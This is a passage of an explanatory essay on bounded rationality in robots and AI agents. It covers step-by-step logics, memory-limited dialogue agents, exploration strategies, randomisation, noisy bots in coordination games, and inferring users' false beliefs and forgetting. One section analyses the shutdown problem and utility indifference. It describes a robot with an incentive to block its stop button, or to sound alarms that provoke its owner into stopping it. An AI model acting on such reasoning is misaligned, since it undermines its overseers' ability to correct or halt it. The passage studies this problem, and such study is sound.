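At step 1 the robot believes S but not yet R. Neither a plain set of rules nor an omniscient logic can express this state. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) suggest in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* that, for an agent reasoning in real time, correcting an error is much the same as withdrawing a conclusion because of new information. Their logic also lets the agent reason about the time that passes while it reasons. If the ramp closes at step 10 and the trip takes four steps, the robot can work out that it has to stop thinking and leave by step 6.

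The drawback is that there is no final set of conclusions to analyse. A belief held at step 5 may be gone at step 6. To predict what a colleague believes at a given moment, the robot must know the colleague's starting beliefs, rules and speed, and simulate every step.

Suspending the contradictory beliefs works only if the robot notices them in time. In classical logic, the proof that a contradiction implies everything takes two steps. S implies "S or the building is on fire", which together with ¬S implies that the building is on fire. A robot with ordinary inference rules could reach this conclusion by step 3.

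A *paraconsistent logic* blocks this proof. One simple kind allows a sentence to be both true and false. Suppose that S is both, and that "the building is on fire" is only false. Then "S or the building is on fire" is true because S is true, and ¬S is true because S is also false. The second step is therefore invalid, because its premises are both true and its conclusion is only false. With such a logic, a robot can represent itself or a colleague as believing both S and ¬S while reasoning sensibly about other things.

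But the blocked step, from "A or B" and "not A" to B, is ordinary reasoning by elimination. In the simplest paraconsistent logics, "if S then R" means only "not S or R", so modus ponens is an instance of the same step and is blocked too. The robot cannot reason from Tuesday to the ramp. Other paraconsistent logics keep modus ponens by giving "if" a stronger meaning.

None of this allows for missing inferences. An agent that believes everything its paraconsistent logic permits is still omniscient about a smaller set of consequences. *Epistemic Logics* concludes that closing an agent's beliefs under a weaker logic does not really solve the problem. A robot that has to act before it finishes reasoning and also cope with contradictory beliefs probably needs two of these repairs together, such as reasoning in steps with rules that do not allow arbitrary conclusions from S and ¬S.

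### What limited attention costs: Design-World

These logics can describe an agent that has not drawn a conclusion, but they do not measure how much the missing conclusion matters. Marilyn Walker investigated this with simulated conversations in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*. People often tell each other things they both already know, as in "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter." In 55 conversations from a radio programme on personal finance, about 12% of utterances were redundant in this way. Walker suspected that these utterances help listeners whose attention is limited.

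In her testbed, Design-World, two programs agree on how to furnish a two-room house. Each program has 12 pieces of furniture worth between 10 and 56 points, and each room takes four. The programs take turns proposing a piece, and each accepts the other's proposal or rejects it in favour of a better one. Both know every piece's value from the start.

Each agent's memory is a three-dimensional grid. A pointer moves through it at random in short steps, and the agent stores each new fact wherever the pointer is. To recall something, the agent searches outwards from the pointer up to a fixed radius, and it can reason only with what it finds there. It is therefore more likely to recall facts it met recently or often. In *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, Walker and Rambow describe a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 locations. With a radius of 1 an agent reaches seven locations,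 and with a radius of 16 it reaches everything it knows. Walker compared low (3 and 4), middle (6 and 7) and high (11 and 16) radii. A radius of 7 had matched people's performance on a test of memory for words, though nobody had tested people on the furniture task.

Walker ran 200 conversations for each strategy at each memory range. The score was the value of the plan minus penalties for messages, inferences and memory searches. The table compares agents that restated a known fact with agents that left it unsaid, when all three penalties were zero.

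| Task | Fact restated | Low memory | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: mistakes only lose points | Value of the proposed piece | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Standard | A used piece is no longer available | Worse | No difference | Better |
| Agents must agree on their reasons | Value of the proposed piece | Better | Better | Better |
| Match colours within a room | The earlier piece that makes a match | Better | No difference | No difference |
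| Match colours across rooms | The earlier piece that makes a match | Better | Better | Better |
| One mistake ruins the plan | A used piece is no longer available | No difference | Better | Better |

(Walker's summary counts the low-memory agents in the last row as gaining too, but the test statistic was 3.64, just below the 3.88 needed for significance.)

Contrary to Walker's expectation, reminders did not help the most forgetful agents in the standard task, because each reminder made the agent unable to recall something else. An agent with very little memory gained more from being able to think of several pieces than from judging one accurately.

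Agents with the most memory had a different problem. They were more likely to plan with furniture they had already used, because nothing in the grid is deleted and a wide search could bring back many old records that a piece was available and too few newer records that it had gone. Walker was unsure whether people make this error in the same way, but admitted to regularly believing there were eggs in the fridge after using them the evening before. Agents with plenty of memory also benefited from reminders when matching colours across rooms, because they could see several possible matches and the reminder led both agents to the same one.

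Some of these results changed with the penalties for searching memory and sending messages. When searching memory carried a high penalty, stating a piece's value helped middle-memory agents in the standard task because it saved the listener a search. When each message deducted 10 points, stating the value hurt low- and high-memory agents. In the task that required agreement on reasons, it still helped low- and middle-memory agents under the same message penalty.

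Walker and Rambow conclude that a speaker needs a model of what the listener is attending to, as well as of what the listener knows. The results support this indirectly. The best strategy depended on the listener's memory and the task, but every agent followed one fixed strategy throughout a conversation, so the experiments did not test a speaker that adapts. Both parties were also programs built around the same theory of memory, so the results are better evidence about how to design such programs than about how people converse.

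### Expecting some beliefs to be false

An agent can have contradictory beliefs without having reasoned badly. Suppose a robot has 500 independent beliefs, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. The robot should expect about five to be false, although it has good reason to hold each one. If the beliefs are not independent, the first figure changes. Beliefs that all come from a single map may stand or fall together, and the chance that all are true could then be as high as 99%. The expected number of false beliefs is still five.

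In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described the *paradox of the preface*. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each of them, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable. But if the book makes 500 claims, the author believes all 500 and also believes that at least one of them is false. These 501 beliefs cannot all be true.

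Many philosophers respond that believing each of several claims does not commit a person to believing all of them together. One reason is that the risk of error can add up across premises. If p implies q, then q is at least as likely as p, so a conclusion drawn from one premise is at least as safe as that premise. But if each premise is 99% likely, two guarantee a conclusion that is at least 98% likely, fifty guarantee only 50%, and a hundred guarantee nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* makes a similar distinction for knowledge, noting that the closure principle for several premises raises concerns that do not seem to apply to the principle for one.

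The paradox is awkward for the standard theory of belief revision, which Makinson later developed with Carlos Alchourrón and Peter Gärdenfors. In this theory, an agent's beliefs include all their logical consequences, and when the agent accepts new information that is itself consistent, it has to give up enough old beliefs to keep the whole set consistent. A robot that accepted "at least one of my 500 beliefs is false" would therefore have to drop one of them. It has no evidence about which one is false, and dropping one at random would hardly raise the chance that the rest are all true. To raise that chance above one half, the robot could keep only 68 beliefs. It would discard the other 432, about 428 of which would be true.

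It makes more sense to keep the beliefs and be careful about combining them. Learning for certain that at least one of the 500 is false raises each one's chance of being false only from 1% to about 1.007%. In the contradiction about the lift, by contrast, the robot holds just three beliefs that conflict. It believes that it is Tuesday, that the lift is shut on Tuesdays, and that the lift is running. One of these must be false, and if they were equally reliable beforehand, each now has about a one-in-three chance of being false, so the robot has good reason to check the calendar. If it has also recorded that it inferred S from the first two beliefs and R from S, it can correct the date and withdraw both conclusions without changing its other beliefs.

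A belief state made of probabilities avoids the paradox, because an agent can consistently assign 99% to each belief and 0.7% to all of them being true together. However, ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that followed it perfectly would have to recognise them all, which is logical omniscience again. A robot can therefore use probabilities to allow for false beliefs, but it needs something like the step-by-step logics to allow for conclusions it has not reached.

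### Attributing beliefs to others

A robot can inspect its own beliefs, but usually not those of other agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a method for inferring another agent's beliefs. An observer treats the agent as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Under Donald Davidson's closely related *principle of charity*, an interpreter should interpret other people as having largely true and consistent beliefs.

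Rationality is a reasonable starting assumption because behaviour is evidence about beliefs only if the two are connected in some sensible way. If a colleague might do anything after learning that the lift is shut, then watching it go to the ramp reveals nothing about what it has learned. Assuming rationality supplies the connection between belief and behaviour, and the observer does not need to see the colleague's program.

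Dennett knows that nobody is perfectly rational. In a passage Jago quotes, he proposes starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards "as circumstances dictate". The observer only needs the agent to be rational enough to reach the implications that matter to what it is doing.

Jago is broadly sympathetic to Dennett's aims but doubts that anyone can do the revising in a principled way. Taken literally, the starting assumption predicts that any student who wants to answer correctly will do very well in a first-year logic exam, and that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic believes all its theorems. Jago thinks the assumption identifies what an agent is *committed* to. If someone accepts some claims and rejects a consequence of them, an observer can fairly point out a mistake. Commitments set an upper limit on what the agent believes and the judgements it has made set a lower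 limit, but it is difficult to determine where between these limits its beliefs lie.

One possible measure of how far to revise comes from Hintikka and the logician Veikko Rantala. They imagine the things a sentence is about as the contents of an urn. Each "every" or "some" nested inside another is a further draw from the urn, so "every tenant has some key" takes two draws. For a reasoner of competence *d*, the contents stay fixed for at least *d* draws and may change afterwards. The reasoner correctly judges the validity of sentences that take up to *d* draws but may misjudge those that take more.

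Jago points out that an agent modelled this way still reasons perfectly when "every" and "some" aren't involved. The robot's beliefs about Tuesday, the lift and the ramp contain neither word, so it still concludes R at once, whatever the value of *d*. Also, no single value of *d* fits people whose competence is uneven. A mathematician who has spent months on a theorem may follow very long arguments about it but make simple mistakes elsewhere, and a logician may prove a hard theorem but have trouble deriving an easier result from it.

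Another measure counts the steps of inference between a belief and the experience that supports it, and removes the most distant beliefs first. It also treats competence as uniform, and the steps often cannot be counted. Suppose a colleague believes T, S and T → S. It may have inferred S from the other two, or it may have seen that the lift was shut (S) and inferred T → S, since in classical logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its second part is. The same three beliefs can therefore reflect different amounts of reasoning, so the observer cannot tell how much to remove.

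Jago prefers to build up an agent's beliefs from below, attributing to it roughly the sentences it could work out within a given time and memory. This applies the active logician's approach to other minds, and it seems right when a prediction depends on a long chain of inference. For short chains, starting from perfect rationality and correcting it case by case may do no harm, even if no general rule governs the corrections. A robot that expects a colleague to get from "the lift is shut" to "use the ramp" will usually be right. Building up from below also requires a guess at the colleague's initial beliefs. Unless the robot can ask, or infer likely false beliefs from the colleague's actions, it will probably have to guess charitably.

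## Building in randomness, optimism and other deliberate departures from accuracy

A robot that assumes its colleagues' beliefs are true, for lack of better information, is probably wrong in some cases. Designers also deliberately build departures from accuracy into an agent's own decisions. Some agents occasionally choose at random, some overrate options they have hardly tried, and some plan as though a particular event could not happen. The inaccuracy may be in the agent's beliefs or only in the numbers it uses to choose, and it may benefit someone other than the agent.

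### Exploring at random and with optimism

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B, and earns 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. If it always takes the route with the higher average reward so far, one late trip can make it abandon the better route permanently. For example, if B is better but the robot's first trip on it is late, B's average is 0. Once A has been on time, its average stays above 0, so the robot never tries B again.

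The simplest remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration. The robot usually takes the route that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe random exploration as the most common kind in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error. They add that it is inefficient because the agent often revisits situations it already knows. With a fixed ε, the robot also keeps taking the worse route sometimes, for as long as it runs. If ε is 10% and the routes' true averages differ by 0.2, it loses an average of 0.01 per trip.

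*Optimism under uncertainty* steers exploration towards options the agent knows little about. A standard version is the upper-confidence rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of trials and n is the number of trials of this option. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. The agent takes the option with the highest score. After 100 trips, the robot's figures might look like this.

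| Route | Trips | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| B | 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The robot takes B, although B has done worse. If B's average stays at 0.4, the robot takes it 25 times before A's score overtakes B's. After that it tries B less and less often. Its total loss from exploring grows only with the logarithm of the number of trips, while the loss from a fixed ε grows in proportion to that number.

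The robot uses the value of 1.36 only to choose a route. It still stores B's average of 0.4 and the count of 10 trips, so it doesn't treat 1.36 as an estimate of B's average, which can't exceed 1. Another common design does store false estimates. It starts every untried route at an unrealistically high value and always picks the route with the highest estimate, so each disappointing trip lowers that route's estimate until another route looks better. The two designs may explore in much the same way, but a user who asks the second robot about an untried route will get a wrong answer.

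Exploring looks irrational only if one judges each choice separately. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the example of ordering at a restaurant. On the last visit, a diner should probably order the best dish so far. On earlier visits, an unfamiliar dish may be worth the risk of a disappointing meal, because a good discovery improves all the later ones. A perfect reasoner would work out the best sequence of orders in advance and would need neither random picks nor a bonus. For most problems this calculation is far too long, and the two rules are substitutes that need much less computation.

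An agent that learns only from fixed data, such as the logs of other robots' trips, has reason to be pessimistic rather than optimistic. An agent that can experiment soon corrects an overestimate by taking the overrated option and seeing the result. An agent limited to fixed data has no way to do this, and the highest of many uncertain averages is quite likely to be inflated by luck. Designers therefore often make such agents pessimistic by subtracting a bonus instead of adding it. Suppose the logs contain the same numbers of trips as the table, but B averaged 0.8. B looks better on average, yet after the subtraction A scores 0.28 and B −0.16, so the robot takes A. The drawback is that the robot may pass up a better route indefinitely because earlier robots seldom used it.

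### Why randomness can help a limited agent

There is a general objection to random choice from Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent assigns a probability to everything it is unsure of and maximises expected utility. If an agent takes action a with probability r and action b otherwise, its expected utility is

r × EU(a) + (1 − r) × EU(b)

The expected value of choosing at random between two options is a weighted average of their expected values, so it can never exceed the better of the two. In Icard's example, a driver reaches a stop sign at an empty crossing. Stopping means a loss of 1.1 in time and wear. Driving through means a loss of 20 if a police officer is watching, which has a 10% chance, so the expected loss is 2 and the driver should stop. Tossing a coin to decide has an expected loss of 1.55, and would be harmless only if the two options were equally good.

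Icard accepts this argument but finds two situations in which an agent should randomise anyway. One is when the agent runs out of time to work out the best choice. It should then take the best-looking option it knows, which may be to choose at random, as it is for a footballer who cannot outguess the goalkeeper before taking a penalty. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that every randomised method has a better alternative that uses no randomness but takes more thought. Even if he was right, the agent may not have time to find that alternative.

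Randomness can also help when memory is limited, even if thinking is free. Suppose the driver will meet 35 stop signs and the wear compounds, so that K stops cost 1.1^K in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, for an expected cost of 27.1, but the driver must keep count to follow it. A driver with no memory of earlier signs must follow the same rule at each one. Always stopping costs 28.1 and always driving through costs 70, but driving through at random one time in ten costs 27.4 on average. Tossing a coin once, at the start, to choose between "always stop" and "always drive through" would not help, for the reason the Bayesian gives. The driver has to randomise afresh at each sign to get a mixture of stops and non-stops, which no deterministic rule without memory can produce.

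The gain there is small, but it is larger in Icard's example of telling two biased coins apart, adapted here to lifts. A good lift works on 99% of trips and a worn one on 90%. A robot starts with no idea which kind it is using and has one bit of memory for its current guess. The best fixed rule is to start with "good", switch to "worn" at the first breakdown and stay there. After 100 trips this guess is right 68% of the time. After 500 it is barely better than chance, because even a good lift has almost certainly broken down by then. If, instead of staying at "worn", the robot switches back to "good" with a probability of about 3% after each successful trip, its guess will be right about 77% of the time, however many more trips it makes.

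More memory would be better still, since a robot that could count breakdowns would soon identify the lift with near certainty. Icard also assumes that randomness requires no resources. Software usually gets its random numbers from a generator that must store far more than one bit between calls, and a robot with that much memory could use it to count breakdowns instead. The argument from memory therefore seems strongest for agents that have a physical source of noise or use one generator for many small decisions.

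Some animals appear to use randomness in this way. In experiments by Armando Machado that Icard describes, pigeons earned food by pecking two keys in well-balanced sequences. They learned to alternate left and right when that was enough, and they also learned left-left-right-right. When the best pattern was eight pecks long, none of them learned it. Almost all of them eventually produced sequences that could not be distinguished from coin tosses in statistical tests. Pecking at random is a good substitute for a pattern too long to remember.

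Limits can also make a habit useful even when it looks like an error. People choosing between A and B may change their minds when someone adds C, an option worse than B in every respect, which seems irrational because nobody would pick C. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Chen and colleagues (2020) found comparing options more effective than calculating their values when there was a lot of noise. A learning agent acquired the habit just by maximising its total reward.

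For example, suppose a robot must choose among three routes whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10. It cannot calculate any of the values, but it can see that B beats C. The expected value of B is then 6.7, because B is the better of two random draws, while that of A is still 5, so the robot should choose B. Without C, it would have had no reason to prefer B to A. If it could calculate the values accurately, C would not affect its choice between A and B. Chen and colleagues' result is several years old and is better treated as a reason to test the habit on a particular agent than as a reason to install it.

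### Random moves that help a group

A random move can also help everyone else even though it leaves the agent that makes it worse off. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for a colouring game. In each session, 20 players in a network had five minutes to choose among three colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. Players could see only their neighbours' colours. Groups often got stuck when some clashes remained but no single player could reduce the number around them by changing colour.

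In most sessions, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three people. The bots normally chose the colour that minimised clashes with their neighbours, but in some sessions they chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The experimenters also varied whether the bots had many neighbours, few neighbours or random positions. All-human groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups whose bots chose at random 10% of the time and held the best-connected positions solved 17 of 20 games, with a median of 103.1 seconds. Bots that never chose at random reduced clashes but prolonged deadlocks, while bots that did so 30% of the time broke deadlocks but caused more clashes.

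Only that one of the nine combinations of noise and position clearly beat the groups without bots. One success in nine comparisons could be luck, though a test of all the conditions together also found a difference. Shirado and Christakis then retested that combination with 340 new players who knew that some of their partners were bots, and the solution times were about the same.

Later work suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the setting. In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) simulated a similar game played only by programs. In sparse networks, too little randomness left deadlocks in place and too much kept disrupting good colourings. In dense networks, random moves only hindered the programs. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima,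 Jones and Christakis (2024) had 1,875 people search 20,000 nouns for the one worth the most points. Bots that passed a randomly chosen guess to a distant part of the network did not reliably help. Bots that passed on the guess most similar to the others seemed to help in easier searches, but not overall.

It also matters whether everyone receives the same error. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Each person saw a thermometer and the others' previous estimates. In some groups, the software altered those estimates by up to 5 units, separately for each reader. In others, it altered each estimate once, so every reader saw the same error. Groups with shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value than groups with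 separate errors. Compared with no noise, separate errors even helped some groups correct themselves. Separate errors partly cancel out, whereas a shared error looks to each reader like independent evidence. When averaged over a whole group of four, shared noise has three times the variance of separate noise of the same size.

Groups of language models can behave too randomly or not randomly enough. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), sixteen models searched a map for high payoffs. A one-sentence instruction to randomise their first choice improved the group's payoff by more than three times the estimated difference between communication networks. Programs that calculated where to look still did better, which is roughly what Jaynes would have predicted. But *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group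 Coordination* (2026) found that models in a different coordination task switched too often and overreacted to feedback. Training them to switch less often was one way to narrow the gap with human groups, and more randomness would presumably have widened it.

### Planning as if an event could not happen

An agent can act on a false assumption without believing it. Suppose a cleaning robot expects a utility of 10 if it finishes the house and 0 if its owner presses the stop button, and it correctly puts the chance of a press at 30%. Its expected utility is 7. Blocking the button would raise this to 10, so the robot has a reason to block it if doing so loses it less than 3 units of utility. Its designer could make it believe that nobody will press the button, but the robot would then misunderstand an owner who walked over to press it.

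Stuart Armstrong proposed another solution, *utility indifference*, in 2010, and he and Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky analysed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). The designer leaves the robot's beliefs alone and changes its utility. If the owner presses the button, the robot receives a compensation:

compensation = E[U_task | no press] − E[U_stop | press]

U_task is the robot's utility for its normal work, and U_stop is its utility for shutting down properly. The robot now expects a total utility of 10 whether or not the owner presses the button, so it gains nothing by blocking the button. It still believes there is a 30% chance of a press, but since a press no longer affects its total, it chooses whatever plan would be best if nobody pressed.

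Such a plan can go badly when somebody presses the button. A robot that may have to stop at any moment should not carry boiling water downstairs, but this one will if it saves time, because the compensation covers any loss that stopping causes. The robot also has no reason to keep the button working, or to install one in any other robot it builds.

A further problem is that the robot may not be indifferent. Suppose a job is equally likely to go well, for a utility of 10, or badly, for 0. If a press is unrelated to how the job goes, the average utility without a press is 5. But the robot could sound an alarm whenever the job goes badly, so that the owner presses the button. The average without a press would then be 10, because only the good cases remain. This gives the robot a reason to provoke its owner into stopping it. The designer can remove this incentive by calculating the first term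 over all cases, as if the button did nothing, but the earlier problems remain. The robot is rational by its own standard, with accurate beliefs and the highest utility it can get, but its owner receives no compensation and has to deal with the boiling water.

### Emotions and human-like failings

One argument for giving agents emotions is that emotions save computation. Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *Can a Rational Agent Afford to Be Affectless?*, suggest that emotional states can manage an agent's computing resources, particularly when it must consider what others know. A state resembling fear might make a robot back away from a falling shelf at once, as Doyle's soldier ducks at the whistle of a shell. This is a quick rule, like the filter in Sloman's architecture, and a designer can judge it by its results whether or not the robot appears emotional.

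Gargano, in *Artificial Emotional Intelligence*, instead proposes agents whose moods lead them to contradict themselves. The agent's utility for a state s at time t is a weighted sum over its preferences p:

u(s, t) = Σ k_p(t) × u_p(s, t)

The weights k_p(t) change with the agent's mood. Suppose smashing a faulty phone brings relief worth 2 and destroys something worth 6. If relief has a weight of 1 when the agent is calm, smashing the phone is worth −4. If anger raises the weight to 5, smashing the phone is worth 4, and the agent does it. Gargano calls this agent rational because it always takes the action with the highest utility at that moment, which is a weak standard. The agent fails Gilboa's test because it would not make the same choice again once calm.

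The usual argument for deliberately giving companion and social robots human-like failings is based on how people respond to them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that people sometimes trust an agent more when it is more human-like, but that imitating human fallibility can make an agent seem untrustworthy. Human-like physical features can improve people's impressions of a machine, but it is an open question whether human-like reasoning does the same. In the colouring game, the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their partners. Bots that copy people can also make a group less effective. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes a cooperative game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

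A human-like failing might still make a robot easier to understand, but the usual tests cannot establish this. Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that crediting a robot with beliefs and desires is separate from expecting it to act sensibly on them. A pedestrian may think a driverless car wants to avoid her and still step back, because she suspects it sometimes acts irrationally. Or she may think its beliefs trigger its movements by fixed rules, without asking whether those rules are rational. The most elaborate questionnaire in this field shows people 34 picture stories about the robot iCub. In one, they choose whether it was trying to cheat at cards or lost its balance. Their answers may show whether they attribute a mind to the robot, but not what they expect it to do next.

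Datteri suggests adapting an experiment that György Gergely and colleagues ran with one-year-olds. The infants watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a goal. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants were more surprised if the ball still took the curved path than if it went straight. They seem to have expected the ball to take the sensible route. A similar test could show whether adults expect this of a robot.

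Staged failings have foreseeable drawbacks. Suppose a companion robot pretends to forget a visitor's name because its designer thought this would be endearing. Its owner may then wonder whether it will remember her tablets. If she learns that its lapses are staged, she may ignore a real fault. The pretence also works only while she is deceived. A chess program that blunders for beginners avoids both problems, because the player chose the level and the blunders affect only the game. The noisy bots did not depend on deception either, since they helped just as much when people knew about them. A designer who wants a robot to seem less coldly perfect could have it admit when it is unsure.

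## Modelling other agents' errors, forgetting and false beliefs

If a robot's owner forgets her tablets, the robot has to work out what she has forgotten from what she does. It needs a model of how people's beliefs and goals lead to their actions, and the model has to allow for mistakes. Otherwise, a single slip could make the robot reject the right explanation and attribute a strange goal to her.

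### Random errors

The simplest allowance is the *noisy-rational model*, in which an agent chooses better options more often, with random errors. The probability of an action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value(a))

An observer calculates the exponential for each option and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it picks at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best option. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, trace the rule to a 1959 book by Duncan Luce and call it one of the most widely used models of bounded decision-making.

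With two options, the chance of picking the better one depends only on β and the gap in value. If one is worth 1 more than the other, an agent with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, so with β = 2 and a gap of 3, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.25%.

The person who walks to the far shop five days in a row shows how an observer can use the formula. Suppose the near shop is worth 1 more than the far one, and β = 2. Each walk to the far shop is then a slip with a probability of 12%, and five independent slips have a probability of about 0.00002. Now suppose the person thinks the near shop is shut, so that the far shop seems worth 1 more. Each walk then has a probability of 88%, and all five have a probability of about 0.53. If the observer began by giving the false belief a 5% chance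 and slips the other 95%, the five walks raise the false belief to

(0.05 × 0.53) / (0.05 × 0.53 + 0.95 × 0.00002) ≈ 99.9%

Each walk multiplies the odds in favour of the false belief by exp(β), so the conclusion depends heavily on how careless the observer assumes the person is.

| Walks to the far shop | Probability of the false belief, β = 2 | Probability of the false belief, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
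| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 28% | 8% |
| 2 | 74% | 13% |
| 3 | 96% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 39% |

These figures hold only if slips are the only other explanation for the walks, since a person who prefers the far shop would walk there too. They also assume that each day's slip is independent. If someone took a wrong turn on Monday and then followed the same route out of habit through Friday, the five walks reflect a single mistake.

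### Inferring beliefs and goals together

The shop calculation is a small case of *inverse planning*, which means inferring an agent's goals, beliefs or limits from its actions by working backwards through a model of how it plans. In general, the observer applies Bayes' rule to every combination of goal and belief:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

For each combination of goal and belief, the observer works out what such an agent would probably do, compares this with what the agent did, and adjusts the combination's probability. A related method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers the rewards an agent is pursuing. This method typically assumes that the agent has an accurate and complete picture of its task, as Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*.

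That assumption can lead an observer to the wrong goal. Suppose a household robot sees a woman walk to the hall before going out. Her umbrella is in the hall, as she knows, and her keys are in the kitchen. The robot thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants her keys and a 20% chance that she wants her umbrella. It knows that she misremembers where her keys are about a quarter of the time. With β = 2 and a gap of 1 between the right room and the wrong one, the calculation is as follows.

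| What she wants | Where she thinks the keys are | Probability beforehand | Chance that she walks to the hall | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Either room | 20% | 88% | 42% |
| Keys | Kitchen (true) | 60% | 12% | 17% |
| Keys | Hall (false) | 20% | 88% | 42% |

She probably wants her keys, and the robot can help most by telling her they are in the kitchen. A robot that assumed her beliefs were accurate would have put a 65% probability on her wanting the umbrella, and would probably have kept quiet.

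### A user whose memories change

The woman's belief stays the same throughout this example. In a longer task, a person learns some things and forgets others, so the observer has to track a changing belief. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) builds a model of this situation on top of a POMDP.

A perfect reasoner in a POMDP can discard its history, because its current belief state already contains all the relevant information. The user in the new model instead keeps a record of past observations and actions, and errors can later enter this record.

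1. The user adds the latest observation o and action a to its memory h̃, and forgetting may then corrupt any part of that memory: h̃ₜ ~ f(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁; θ).
2. The user works out a belief state from what it now remembers: b̃ₜ = P(sₜ | h̃ₜ), where s is the true state of the world.
3. The user picks an action with the noisy-rational formula: P(a | b̃ₜ) ∝ exp(β × Q(b̃ₜ, a; θ)).

The number θ measures how limited the user's memory is, and Q is the long-run reward the user can expect from an action, given its belief. The user has to recompute its belief from the whole remembered sequence each time, because changing one old memory affects everything inferred from it. For example, someone who forgets putting a phone on the piano also loses the reason for not searching the bedroom.

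In this model, only the user's memory is faulty. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly to a flawed record and then chooses sensibly given the resulting beliefs. Its policy also suits its memory, because Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of θ.

The test environment for the model was a T-maze, a small grid with a corridor, a room at the bottom and two possible exits at the top. The room contains an object, such as a ball, and the user earns a reward for leaving by the exit marked with the same object. The reward shrinks with each step, and the wrong exit earns nothing. The user sees only the nine squares around it, so it has to look at the object, remember it and then walk to the exits. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. Training produced different behaviour at different forgetting rates.

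| Forgetting rate θ | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and walks straight to the correct exit |
| 0.4 | Looks several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Forgets on the way and goes back to check |
| 1 | Never looks, and guesses |

Looking several times works because the user forgets each memory separately. At θ = 0.4, a single memory has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of four equally old memories lasts that long. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see the repeated looks only as wasted time. The guesser also behaves sensibly, since a user that forgets everything at once gains nothing by looking.

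### Working out how much the user forgets

An assistant has to infer the user's forgetting rate, θ, and current memories from the user's actions. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the assistant also sees the user's observations. An exact calculation would have to consider every way the memories could have changed, and the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable.

They used a *nested particle filter* instead. A particle is a guess weighted by how plausible it is. Each outer particle is a guess at the forgetting rate θ and has its own inner particles, which are guesses at what a user with that rate remembers now. After each action, the filter goes through four steps.

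1. It moves every guessed memory forward by one step, applying the forgetting rate that goes with it.
2. It computes the belief state that a user with that memory would have.
3. It calculates how likely such a user would be to take the action that the real one took.
4. It multiplies the weight of each guessed memory by this probability, multiplies the weight of each forgetting rate by the weighted average over its memories, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

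For example, suppose the user saw the ball once and has since had two chances to forget it. The observer gives forgetting rates of 0.1 and 0.7 an equal chance. At the lower rate the user still remembers with a probability of 0.9² = 81%, and at the higher rate with a probability of 0.3² = 9%. The user now turns back towards the room. Suppose a user who remembers the ball would do so 5% of the time, and one who has forgotten it 80% of the time. The probability of turning back is then

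- at θ = 0.1: 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 0.80 = 0.19
- at θ = 0.7: 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73

This one action raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 79%, and the probability that the user has forgotten the ball from 55% to 95%. At that moment, an assistant most needs to know whether the user has forgotten the ball.

In the experiments, the filter's estimate of θ was off by an average of 0.0087 after 100 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 for every user would have been off by 0.27. Most of the improvement came within 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. Some forgetting rates were hard to tell apart at first. In one run, the filter took time to settle on the true rate of 0.4 rather than 0.6. The estimate improved more slowly, and ended with a larger error, when the user's actions were very random.

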